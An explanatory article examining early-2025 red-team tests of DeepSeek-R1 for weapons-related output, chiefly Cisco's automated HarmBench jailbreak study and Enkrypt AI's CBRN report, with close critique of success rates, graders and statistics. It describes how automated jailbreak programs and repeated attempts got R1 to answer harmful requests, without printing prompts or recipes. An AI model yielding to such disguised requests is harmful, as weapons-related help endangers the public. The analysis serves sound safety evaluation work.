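# Early-2025 tests of DeepSeek-R1 for biological and chemical weapons content

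## What DeepSeek-R1 is and how testers measure harmful answers

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before its final answer, and DeepSeek lets users read those steps. Within three weeks, security firms, university researchers, a rival developer and a newspaper had warned that R1 would produce dangerous material, some of it about biological and chemical weapons. Several of them said it did so more readily than leading American models.

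DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. People could use R1 through DeepSeek's website or its paid API, which lets other software send questions to the model. They could also download R1's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model writes. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies. On the same day, DeepSeek released six smaller models that also carry the R1 name. It made them by "distillation", training existing small models on R1's output. The largest has 70 billion parameters (individual weights), compared with R1's 671 billion.

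"Open weights" is a more exact term for such a release than "open source", which many people use. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the competing Claude models, objected to "open source" in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk because a model has no source code to read, "just a bunch of numbers". Any company can host R1 itself, as The Pragmatic Engineer pointed out, and DeepSeek cannot recall those copies or control what their owners do with them. An owner can, for instance, train a copy further. DeepSeek's own researchers, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), concede in *DeepSeek-R1* that this could damage the safety protections inside the model.

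Testers had good reason to hurry. DeepSeek's sudden success upset the stock markets on Monday 27 January, and within days its app was the most popular download in the United States, as Meyer reported in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (2025). The White House said the National Security Council was looking into the implications. Researchers at Cisco, the American networking company, said they tested R1 because a week of headlines about its performance had included little about its security.

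### The probes in order

KELA, a firm that sells intelligence about cybercrime, published first. Its *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) is dated Monday 27 January, and Meyer gives the same date. KELA said it had obtained instructions for toxins and explosives from the model, among many other things.

Two more reports appeared on Friday 31 January. In one, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated test using requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The date of that report comes from Dyos (2025), *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. The other was a press release in which Enkrypt AI (2025), a company that sells AI security tools, said R1 was eleven times more likely than o1 to generate harmful content.

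Amodei spoke next, in an interview that Schneider (2025) published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February. Its listed subjects include DeepSeek's willingness to generate bioweapons information. The Wall Street Journal then published an article by Sam Schechner about tests run by the newspaper and by AI safety experts. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted it on 10 February as *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* (Schechner, 2025). The original appeared by 9 February, because Kowatek's *DeepSeek’s R1 reportedly ‘more vulnerable’ to jailbreaking than other AI models* (2025), a repost with that date, summarises it.

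Most of these testers had a commercial interest in the results. KELA ended its post by inviting readers to try its testing platform. Cisco urged companies to buy third-party safeguards and mentioned its own product. Anthropic competes directly with DeepSeek. These interests are a reason to examine the method behind each headline, though they don't make the findings wrong.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

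A harmless example can explain three terms used in these tests. Suppose a bakery trains its chatbot to keep its lemon cake recipe secret. A customer who types "How do you make the lemon cake?" has made a direct request, which is a plain question with no disguise. If the chatbot declines to answer, that is a refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the recipe despite the training.

Now suppose the bakery hires a tester, who asks the chatbot 20 different questions about the recipe. The chatbot gives something away on 5 of them and declines the other 15. The attack success rate (ASR) is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The grader is the person or program that decides which replies count as giving something away.

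A high ASR means the model blocked few harmful prompts, but the number is easy to misread as the share it blocked. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% of the harmful prompts in the Cisco test, which would be an ASR of 14%. But SecurityWeek gives o1's ASR in the same test as 26% and puts every other model except R1 between 36% and 96%, so no model scored 14%. CSIS seems to have mistaken an ASR for a blocking rate, which made one of the weaker results look like the best.

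An ASR also depends on how hard the tester tried. If one tester asks the bakery's chatbot each question once and another rewords every question until something works, the second will usually report a higher ASR. Cisco defined its rate as the percentage of harmful behaviours for which its program found a jailbreak, so a behaviour counted after one success, no matter how many attempts failed first. In a later Cisco paper, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared tests that use a single message with tests that spread the attempt over a conversation. They found that the two methods ranked the same models in a different order, and concluded that a single-message ASR may be too little to base a safety decision on.

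A table that puts rates for direct requests and jailbreaks in the same column should always label which is which. The first kind of rate covers what a casual user gets by simply asking, and the second covers what someone gets by working to defeat the safeguards. Schechner separates the two in his article. Guo and colleagues used the cleanest method, putting the same questions to R1 both ways and reporting the results side by side.

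Graders vary too. Cisco used software to detect refusals and had people check the jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers as unsafe, safe or rejected. Separating safe answers from rejected ones is useful because a model can respond to a question without refusing or causing harm, by explaining the danger and leaving out harmful details. A test that only looks for refusals may count such an answer as a failure. They checked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts against human judgments and found agreement above 95%. When they used a smaller model to grade HarmBench, they found the results unreliable and replaced it. An ASR therefore depends partly on the grader, and a report that doesn't describe the grader is incomplete.

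### Four questions about an answer

Suppose that the success rate is right and the grader was careful. That still leaves open how dangerous the answers were. A test of a model can settle any of four questions, and they get harder, and more informative, in this order:

1. Did the model answer?
2. Was the answer on the harmful subject?
3. Was it correct, and specific enough to use?
4. Did it help anyone do more than a search engine would?

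The bakery example shows how much these measures differ. If the chatbot replies that it would be delighted to help and that cakes make lovely presents, software that looks for the usual phrases of refusal may well record a success, even though the reply contains no recipe. If it lists ingredients for a lemon cake, the answer is on the subject, but the tester has to ask a baker or bake the cake to find out whether the list is right. Even a perfect recipe does the bakery little harm if the same recipe is already in widely sold cookbooks.

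Testers can find out cheaply whether a model answers a prompt. Cisco said its entire assessment cost less than $50. Checking that an answer stays on the subject requires a grader to read its content, which can also be automated.

Checking whether an answer is correct takes far more work than checking whether the model gave one. For a weapons question, the grader has to be a specialist, since a layperson can't tell a working method from confident nonsense, and nobody can responsibly test the instructions by following them. KELA reported, for example, that R1 had produced a table of private details about senior OpenAI employees, but added that the details appeared to be false, since DeepSeek had no access to OpenAI's records. If testers only count answers, this is a successful attack, even though the table was close to worthless as a leak of personal data. An answer about a toxin can be wrong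 in the same way, and a reader without training could not tell.

The comparison with a search engine is about uplift, the researchers' term for how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm beyond what other sources already allow. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued that a model with weak restrictions can make it easier to do harm even when the information is already on the internet, because the model gathers scattered material and puts it in a form that a beginner can act on. Unit 42 accepted the usual objection to alarm about chatbots, that the information is already online, for several of the things it got DeepSeek's models to describe, such as simple incendiary weapons and spying software.

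That reply is plausible, but a chat transcript can't confirm it. To confirm it, testers would have to compare how well people do with the model against how well similar people do with only the ordinary sources. They would also have to account for the parts of weapons work that no text supplies, such as materials and practical skill.

A low success rate in a test is fairly good evidence of safety against the attacks used, because a model that reliably refuses a request produces no text that could be accurate or help anybody. A high success rate is much weaker evidence of danger, because an answer settles only the first of the four questions.

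### The bare model and DeepSeek's service

"DeepSeek" is the name of a company, its models and the chatbot that runs on them, as Bergmann notes in *DeepSeek*, an IBM guide. The shared name makes the tests hard to interpret, because the model and the chatbot have different defences.

The bare model is the set of weights, run on someone's computers with nothing added. It still has some safety training. Guo and colleagues describe a late stage of training that rewarded R1 for safe answers. A second model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, provided the reward. Any tendency to refuse that R1 acquired this way is part of the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it.

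DeepSeek's own service filters conversations with the model using what the company calls its risk control system. After each exchange, a program compares the user's message with a list of keywords and flags any conversation that matches. The system sends flagged conversations to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the company, along with written safety standards that forbid, among other things, advice on making weapons or controlled biochemicals. It then uses V3's review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. The risk control system does not come with the model's weights, and Guo and colleagues advise anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar one.

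The account of the filter appears in a later revision of the paper, which uses benchmark results from April 2025, so it is uncertain whether the filter worked the same way in the last week of January, when the first testers were working.

A result is hard to interpret when the tester does not say which version was tested. Unit 42 wrote that it had "no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently", but DeepSeek has since reported figures in which the filter removes most of the unsafe answers. KELA's screenshots show DeepSeek's own chat service, so any filter running at the time failed to stop those answers. Cisco did not say how it accessed the model. Its team fixed the temperature, a setting for how much chance affects the choice of each word, which chat windows do not usually let users control. This suggests that Cisco used an API or a private copy, though it does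 not show whose. Dyos nonetheless presented Cisco's result as a failing of "the company's chatbot".

This problem is worse in comparisons with American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of o1 or Claude, so outsiders can only test those models together with any filters their developers have added. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this about the figures for rival models in their own tables. If the comparison uses a copy of R1 without filters, some of the gap may come from the American developer's filters.

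Tests of the bare model still matter because anyone with enough hardware can run R1 without the filter, and a person who wants help with a weapon has every reason to do so. Tests of the service are more relevant to the millions of people who installed the app in January 2025.

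## Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania: 50 prompts and a 100% success rate

Cisco reported that its automated jailbreaking program had worked against R1 on all 50 harmful requests. The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Dyos asked DeepSeek for comment and got no immediate reply.

The 50 prompts covered cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and several other subjects, and the 100% success rate is for all of them combined. It is a fairly good measure of how easily a determined attacker could jailbreak R1 in general, but it is weak evidence about chemical and biological weapons because only a handful of the prompts can have been about them.

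### What HarmBench contains

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled the requests in *HarmBench* so that researchers could compare jailbreaks. Earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, which made their results hard to compare. The collection has 510 requests, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. Cisco drew on the text-only requests.

To decide what counted as harmful, Mazeika and colleagues combined the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. They then wrote requests that would break a law or a widely held norm, and sorted them into seven categories:

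- cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion
- chemical and biological weapons and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation and disinformation
- harassment and bullying
- other illegal activities
- general harm

HarmBench's chemical and biological category covers both weapons and illegal drugs. A success there may therefore mean that a model gave harmful information about a street drug, which has nothing to do with mass casualties. Calling a figure for this category a "bioweapons" figure is an overstatement.

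The text requests also divide by form into 200 "standard" requests that stand alone, 100 "contextual" ones that come with a passage of background text, and 100 that ask for copyrighted books or lyrics. Mazeika and colleagues included the contextual requests because they wanted some tasks that a search engine could not do. To check this, one of them took 20 requests at random from each of two older collections and from HarmBench's contextual set, and spent ten minutes looking for answers on Google. The search found answers to half or slightly more of the requests from the older collections and to none of the contextual ones. The 200 standard requests follow the pattern of the older collections, so answering one may give a user little more than a short search would.

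Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the model did the requested task or clearly tried to, so a program that doesn't run still counts. They chose this rule because an incompetent model would otherwise look safe. Replies don't count if they are vague or very short, or if they discuss the subject without doing the task. A complete answer still counts if it opens with a warning.

A HarmBench success rate measures how often a model attempts harmful tasks, so a fluent but useless recipe scores the same as a working one.

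### How Cisco ran the test

Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, with every request equally likely to be chosen, and ran its jailbreaking program on them against six models. HarmBench's requests are plain, and Cisco's program disguised them, although Fortune's Dyos described the 50 as common jailbreak prompts.

Using an attack program makes a large difference to the score. The program Cisco used was a successor to TAP, an earlier attack by the same team. Mazeika and colleagues had tested TAP on older models, including GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. When they made the standard requests directly, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 7%. It complied with about 42% under TAP and about 82% under a variant of TAP. Cisco's figures all come from attacks, and its post gives no direct-request rate for R1 to compare them with.

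There is also a difference in how the two teams count. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of attempts that succeed. For a given request, if an attack produces N disguised versions, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if version i works and 0 if it doesn't. Cisco, by contrast, counted a request as soon as one attempt worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

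$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model refuses 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. At an 80% refusal rate, the chance is nearly 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the program learns from its failures, which helps the attacker further. A 100% success rate is therefore compatible with a model that refuses most of the time. Cisco did not state how many attempts its program made per request, so readers can't tell whether R1 complied on the first attempt or only after repeated attempts.

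Cisco's way of counting still makes sense for its purpose, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Cisco ran every model at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the output, and called this "the most conservative setting". A low temperature makes results easier to reproduce, which is a good reason to use it, but it is not designed to strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards. ITPro, a British technology site, mistakenly took Cisco's phrase to mean that each model was following its safety rules as strictly as possible.

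The grading is harder to assess. Cisco wrote that every prompt had obtained "an affirmative answer". It mentioned human checks on the jailbreaks, but elsewhere in the same post it attributed the low cost of the test to "an entirely algorithmic validation methodology". These descriptions seem to conflict, though perhaps people checked only a sample or only the doubtful cases.

How many replies Cisco's staff checked matters, because software that only looks for refusals is unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human verdicts on 600 replies. A grader that mainly looked for refusals agreed with the humans about 70% of the time. HarmBench's grader, a language model they had trained for the job, agreed about 93% of the time. Cisco did not say that it used HarmBench's grader. If its staff read all 50 of R1's replies, the 100% probably means that all 50 gave answers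 on the harmful subject. If they read only a few, some of the others could have begun agreeably but contained nothing harmful.

Jailbreaks also make grading harder, because a disguise can change a question so much that any developer would permit the answer. The research organisation FAR.AI made this point when it introduced *ClearHarm*, a later collection of requests that have no legitimate use, all about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional or cyber weapons. A model should refuse these however the user frames them. Mazeika and colleagues filtered out requests that many people might make innocently when they built HarmBench, but a program that rewords the remaining requests can make them ambiguous again.

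### Six categories or seven

Cisco wrote in its summary that the 50 requests covered six categories of harm, and in its account of the method that HarmBench has seven. Both statements can be true if the sample contained nothing from one category. Dyos's article suggests that the missing category was copyright, since it lists content matching all the others: misinformation, chemical recipes, cybercrime instructions, and harassing, harmful or illegal content. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* also includes chemical and biological prompts among the six.

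The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 400, and a random draw of 50 from the full set would include none of them about twice in ten million tries. Cisco's team probably removed the copyright requests first and sampled from the remaining 300.

Leaving out copyright would be reasonable in a test about safety, but it tends to raise the scores. Mazeika and colleagues count a copyright attack as successful only if the model reproduces the protected text, a much stricter rule than "clearly tried", and success rates there are low. One attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 67% of standard requests but 11% of copyright requests. The 100% for R1 therefore applies to the other six categories, and R1 might well have scored lower on the whole benchmark.

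### The six results

ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* gives a success rate for every model, ranging from 26% to 100%. It lists both Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's reasoning model that Cisco tested, at 26%. The Claude figure needs correcting, because SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a range of 36% to 96% for every model except R1 and o1.

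Judging by ITPro's own details, 36% is almost certainly right and the 26% looks like a slip. ITPro reports that Claude's rate was 87.5% on cybercrime and averaged 26.24% across the other categories. The simplest way to get 87.5% is 7 successes out of 8, which leaves 42 requests. A rate of 26.24% on those gives about 11 more successes, for a total of 18 out of 50, or 36%.

The table converts each rate into a count out of 50. The 95% interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, if the 50 prompts are a fair sample of the set Cisco drew them from. The last column counts the prompts that failed against each model but succeeded against R1, assuming Cisco used the same 50 for every model, as its description suggests.

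| Model | Success rate | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval | Requests separating it from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 | 93–100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 48 | 86–99.5% | 2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 43 | 73–94% | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 32 | 49–77% | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 18 | 23–51% | 32 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 13 | 15–40% | 37 |

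R1's interval starts at 93% because a model with a true rate of 93% would still score 50 out of 50 about one time in forty. Fifty requests are therefore too few to show whether attacks always succeed or nearly always do. For most purposes the difference matters little, since a 93% success rate is enough for an attacker.

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That is true of o1-preview and Claude, but it is hard to defend for Llama because the sample is so small. If R1 and Llama were equally easy to jailbreak, each would be equally likely to be the one that resisted when their results differed. They differed on only two requests, and Llama was the one that resisted both times. Both differences would favor the same model half the time by chance, so the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.5. The data therefore contain no real evidence that R1 was worse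 than Llama under this attack.

Seven requests succeeded against R1 but not GPT-4o, and none did the reverse. Seven coin tosses all land the same way about once in 64 tries, which gives a p-value of about 0.016, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But Cisco compared R1 with five models, and the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons raises the p-value fivefold, to about 0.08. R1 was probably somewhat easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o, but the test is too small to say so with confidence. The gaps with Gemini, Claude and o1-preview are far too large for chance to explain.

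A few people noticed this at the time. Fisher (2025), in *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*, wrote that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had signed up more than a million paying business users despite GPT-4o's 86% attack success rate. One of the first comments under Cisco's post made the same point about the chart.

A score close to 100% was not new either. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues recorded a 97.5% success rate on the standard requests for one attack against Zephyr 7B, a small open model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harmful output. By contrast, none of the attacks they ran on Claude 2 succeeded on more than 2% of those requests. R1's result puts it among the models with little effective protection, which on Cisco's figures also include one of Meta's most capable models at the time.

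Llama 3.1 and R1, which have the two highest rates in the table, are also both open-weights models, so filters around the closed models may explain part of the gap. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the Claude and Gemini models of 2023, they could not turn off the APIs' filters, so they could not measure the models alone. As far as they knew, OpenAI's API had no such filters. If that was still true in January 2025, the comparison with GPT-4o is fairer to R1 than the comparison with Claude, and GPT-4o's rate is also one of the closest to R1's in the table.

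### How many of the 50 were about weapons

Cisco published its results for chemical and biological weapons in a table of categories alongside its overall results. Because R1 failed on all 50 prompts, it also failed on every prompt in this category. That result is of limited value because it rests on few prompts.

The 50 requests were spread over six categories, an average of just over eight each, which is consistent with Claude's 7 out of 8 on cybercrime. The chemical and biological category could plausibly have had seven requests. For 7 successes out of 7, the 95% interval for the success rate starts at about 59%. It would start at about 69% for ten out of ten and 48% for five out of five. In each case, the test is compatible with R1 resisting a quarter or more of such requests in a larger sample.

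Some of the seven prompts were presumably about drugs. If four were about weapons, the confidence interval for their success rate starts at 40%. The result then shows that Cisco's program could get R1 to attempt answers on weapons, but gives very little information about how often it would succeed.

The contrast with American models is even weaker on this subject, and there may be none with Llama and GPT-4o. Llama refused only 2 of the 50 requests, and GPT-4o only 7. If seven requests were chemical or biological, and each model's refusals fell at random across the 50, there is a 74% chance that Llama refused none of those seven and a 32% chance that GPT-4o refused none. So it would not be surprising if R1, Llama and GPT-4o had all failed on every chemical and biological request. In that case, Cisco's test would give no reason to single out R1 among the three on weapons.

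Refusals aren't spread randomly across topics. Developers may train their models harder on weapons than on rude messages, which could shift the result in either direction. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates were similar across categories when averaged over many models, but that individual models had their own weaknesses. For Llama 2 and the GPT models, misinformation was the easiest category for attackers. For Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, and Starling, an American one, it was chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A model's overall rate is thus a poor guide to its rate on weapons. In Cisco's test, for example, attacks on Claude succeeded 87.5% of the time on cybercrime and about 26% of the time elsewhere.

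There are too few chemical and biological requests to establish a difference between R1 and even o1-preview, the strongest performer. At its overall rate, o1-preview would have resisted about five of seven. Five requests that all favour o1-preview over R1 give a paired p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Given the large overall gap, o1-preview was quite likely much harder than R1 to jailbreak on weapons, but that is an inference from the other subjects.

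A test designed to study weapons content would have used many more weapons requests, left out the requests about drugs, and had a specialist read the answers. The whole exercise cost less than $50, so Cisco could easily have afforded more requests, though a specialist would have cost a good deal more.

### Did cheap training weaken the safeguards?

Cisco said its findings suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own reasoning steps; and distillation. According to Cisco, R1 had reportedly cost about $6 million to train, compared with hundreds of millions for leading models.

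ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked these methods to R1's performance in the test, and the test's design could not have produced any. Cisco compared six finished models from five companies. The models differ in cost, but also in their training data, their size, the filters around them and the effort their developers put into safety. Testing the claim would require training the same starting model twice, once with the cheaper methods and once without, and attacking both versions.

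What the test did produce fits the claim badly. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o came from two of the richest companies in the industry, and Cisco's program succeeded against them on 96% and 86% of requests. If a small budget explains R1's 100%, something else has to explain theirs. Reasoning can't be the culprit by itself either, because o1-preview is also a reasoning model and did best of the six. Distillation could account for weak safeguards in the smaller models that DeepSeek made from R1's output, but hardly in R1 itself. (Cisco did not say which size it tested. A reader asked in the comments.)

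The broader idea that training decides how well a model resists attack has better support. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance within a family of models, but large differences between families, and concluded that training data and procedures mattered far more than size. They also showed that added protection can take little computing. They gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, 16 hours of extra safety training on one machine with eight processors. The attack used in that training then succeeded about 6% of the time, compared with about 30% for the best of the earlier models. Against TAP, however, the same model still failed on 61% of the text requests, and no model in the study resisted attacks in general.

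DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, gave Wired a slightly different account, quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. He spoke of a "trade-off" and said that DeepSeek had perhaps not invested in working out what safety measures the model needed. On this account, the problem was that DeepSeek spent too little on safeguards, and its cheap methods did no damage. A reader commenting on Cisco's post made much the same objection, arguing that "compromised" was the wrong word for safeguards that DeepSeek might never have tried hard to build.

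Sampath's explanation is more believable than the post's because it doesn't require reinforcement learning or reasoning to be harmful in themselves. But it is still a guess about DeepSeek's spending, based on how R1 behaved. DeepSeek's researchers have described a stage of safety training for R1, so the company did not ignore safety entirely. That stage may have been too small, or it may have dealt with plain requests and done little against disguised ones. The test used only disguised requests, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

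Other researchers doubted that the weakness was peculiar to DeepSeek. On 3 February 2025, three days after Cisco's post, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) reported in *Illusory Safety* that R1's safeguards were "illusory and easily removed". They said the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Customers can train those three models further, and the finding concerns that kind of access, so it does not contradict the low attack success rates that Cisco found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. It does make DeepSeek's budget seem less necessary as an explanation for R1's weakness.

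Cisco had a commercial reason to favor its own explanation. If cheaper training produces less safe models, companies that adopt cheap models need to buy protection separately, and Cisco sells it. The test used a method similar to the one in Cisco's product, AI Defense. Cisco's commercial interest casts little doubt on the success rates, which others could check for a small sum, but it is a reason to be more careful with the explanation, because Cisco did not publish enough to check it.

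Pelrine reports in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much later model, including on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A published jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked without changes. This suggests that DeepSeek has not made resistance to jailbreaks a priority, which is close to what Sampath said. But when Conley and Chang tested a group of leading models for Cisco in 2026, they found none safe enough to rule out harm from a persistent attacker, so large budgets have not solved the problem either.

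HarmBench has lost much of its use for ranking models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, lists the benchmark as saturated, which normally means that scores are bunched too close to the limit to tell models apart. According to the entry, Stanford's safety leaderboard puts each HarmBench request to the model directly and uses its own grader. HarmBench scores from that leaderboard and from Cisco have little in common beyond the questions, and R1 can do respectably on one test and fail completely on the other.

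## Enkrypt AI: a 13% rate and the claim of 3.5 times more CBRN content

On 31 January 2025, the day Cisco published its results, Enkrypt AI announced that R1 was 3.5 times more likely than o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to produce "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) content". Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives the rate behind this claim ("red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). R1 produced such content in 13% of the attacks, while Cisco reported a rate of 100% for its jailbreaks.

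Enkrypt AI tested R1 for CBRN content, bias, toxic language, insecure code and "harmful" output such as criminal advice. It compared R1 with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3 Opus. Its account of the CBRN test consists of seven sentences and one sample answer. Only one sentence describes the method, which was to put "malicious queries" to the model.

The 13% is probably a rate for direct requests. Enkrypt AI said it had disguised its requests in the harmful-content test, but it mentioned no disguise for the CBRN queries, and the one it published is a plain question. That reading isn't certain, because the firm also called the queries "attacks" and defined the test as checking whether a model "can be manipulated".

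### From the ratio back to the rates

Enkrypt AI printed R1's rate but gave the other models' results only as ratios: R1 was 3.5 times as vulnerable as o1 and Claude 3 Opus, and twice as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Division gives the missing rates:

$$\frac{13\%}{3.5}\approx 3.7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{13\%}{2}=6.5\%$$

Out of every 100 queries, R1 gave a harmful answer to 13, GPT-4o to six or seven, and o1 and Claude 3 Opus to about four each. These figures are approximate because the firm rounded its ratios loosely. On one page it reported that R1 was "4x" as likely as o1 to write insecure code, and on another that it was 4.5 times as likely. If the firm rounded the 3.5 ratio to the nearest half, the rate for o1 could be from 3.3% to 4.2%.

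R1 gave 3.5 times as many harmful answers as o1. The same results can sound less alarming when stated as the share of attacks each model withstood, which was 87% for R1 and about 96% for o1. A reader needs the rates to judge the ratio, since a rate 3.5 times higher than a tiny one can still be small.

For CBRN, Enkrypt AI's press release gave the ratio and described the sample answer but left out the percentage. It did give the share of attacks that succeeded in each of the other four tests: 83% for bias, 78% for insecure code, 45% for harmful content and 6.68% for toxic language. It also left out the CBRN comparison with GPT-4o, where the gap was smaller. According to the report, R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, but the press release compared its bias only with that of Claude 3 Opus, which did much better.

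Enkrypt AI rated R1's CBRN risk "HIGH". It gave the same rating in all five tests, although the success rates ranged from 6.68% to 83%, and it did not say what rate would count as medium or low. The ratings may reflect a model's rank, since for toxic language Enkrypt AI noted that R1 was in the bottom fifth of more than 100 models on its leaderboard. The web version of the report, Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), also has a table based on a list of AI risks from NIST, the American standards institute. The table marks R1 as "Highly Vulnerable" on CBRN. It gives the same mark for environmental impact, which none of the five tests measured.

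A 13% rate could still justify a "HIGH" rating. If those answers had been usable instructions for nerve agents, one in eight would be far too many. Whether the rating is right depends on what the firm counted as a harmful answer.

### Chemistry, biology and cybersecurity

Enkrypt AI wrote that the test measures how far a model can be made to produce "graduate level Chemical, Biological, and Cybersecurity related content". This definition leaves out the radiological and nuclear weapons that CBRN normally covers, and adds cybersecurity. The press release then spelled out the abbreviation in the usual way, which attributed to R1 radiological and nuclear failures that the firm had not described testing.

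Including cybersecurity also makes the 13% hard to use as a figure for chemical and biological content. Suppose a third of the queries were about hacking. An overall rate of 13% could then mean that R1 answered 30% of the hacking queries and only 4.5% of those on chemistry and biology, or none of the hacking queries and 19.5% of the others. In another of the firm's tests, R1 wrote insecure code in 78% of the attacks, which suggests that it was not especially cautious about computer crime.

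"Graduate level" is also a problem because it describes how advanced an answer is, and advanced chemistry is mostly harmless. If the grader enforced the phrase, a model could also do well by knowing too little to give a graduate-level answer. The score would then reflect both a model's willingness to answer and its knowledge.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public test that also covers chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Specialists wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to weapons work or lies close to it, and the team removed anything sensitive so that it could publish the set. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but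 a model with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed for a weapon.

It is unclear whether Enkrypt AI used WMDP. The matching subjects suggest that it did, and using WMDP would explain why a CBRN test included cybersecurity. But the firm's report doesn't name WMDP, and the firm can't simply have given R1 the questions and scored the answers, because random guessing among WMDP's four options would get 25% right, nearly twice R1's 13%. The firm would have had to rewrite them as open questions, like its published example. Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025), a later post about a Microsoft leaderboard, describes WMDP and the firm's own CBRN test separately, which counts slightly against a connection.

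WMDP's questions cover knowledge that its creators considered safe to publish. If the firm based its queries on them, the 13% mainly measures how often R1 would discuss advanced science related to weapons. The only published example is a discussion of this kind.

### The mustard gas answer

The example is a question about how sulfur mustard (mustard gas) damages DNA. R1's response explained the chemical reactions involved but did not cover how to make the agent, obtain its ingredients, store it or use it.

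This is textbook toxicology. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*, which relayed the firm's findings, noted that scientists have known about these reactions for years. The reactions are also useful in medicine, where nitrogen mustards, close chemical relatives of mustard gas, treat cancer by damaging the DNA of dividing cells. A pharmacology student might well need to answer the same question in an exam.

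Enkrypt AI's press release called the answer "a clear biosecurity threat." Sulfur mustard is a chemical weapon, not a biological one, so "biosecurity" is the wrong word. The company's larger mistake was to treat an explanation of how a poison works as help with using it. An attacker would have to make or steal mustard gas and then spread it, and knowing what it does to DNA doesn't help with any of those steps.

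The only evidence of what Enkrypt AI counted as a success is an answer that most chemistry teachers would be happy to give. The firm may have chosen its mildest success on purpose, because a company should not print a working recipe for a chemical weapon, so the unpublished answers could be much worse. But it could have described those answers in general terms, for example by reporting how many contained production steps, without revealing anything dangerous.

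Samples from the firm's other tests suggest that it counted successes generously. Enkrypt AI told journalists that R1 had drafted "a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations". The text in the report is an essay about how terrorists recruit, and the aim stated in its introduction is to help counter them. The sample from the insecure-code test is a short program for DOS, a 1980s operating system. The program stays in the computer's memory after it finishes, as some viruses and plenty of ordinary software did.

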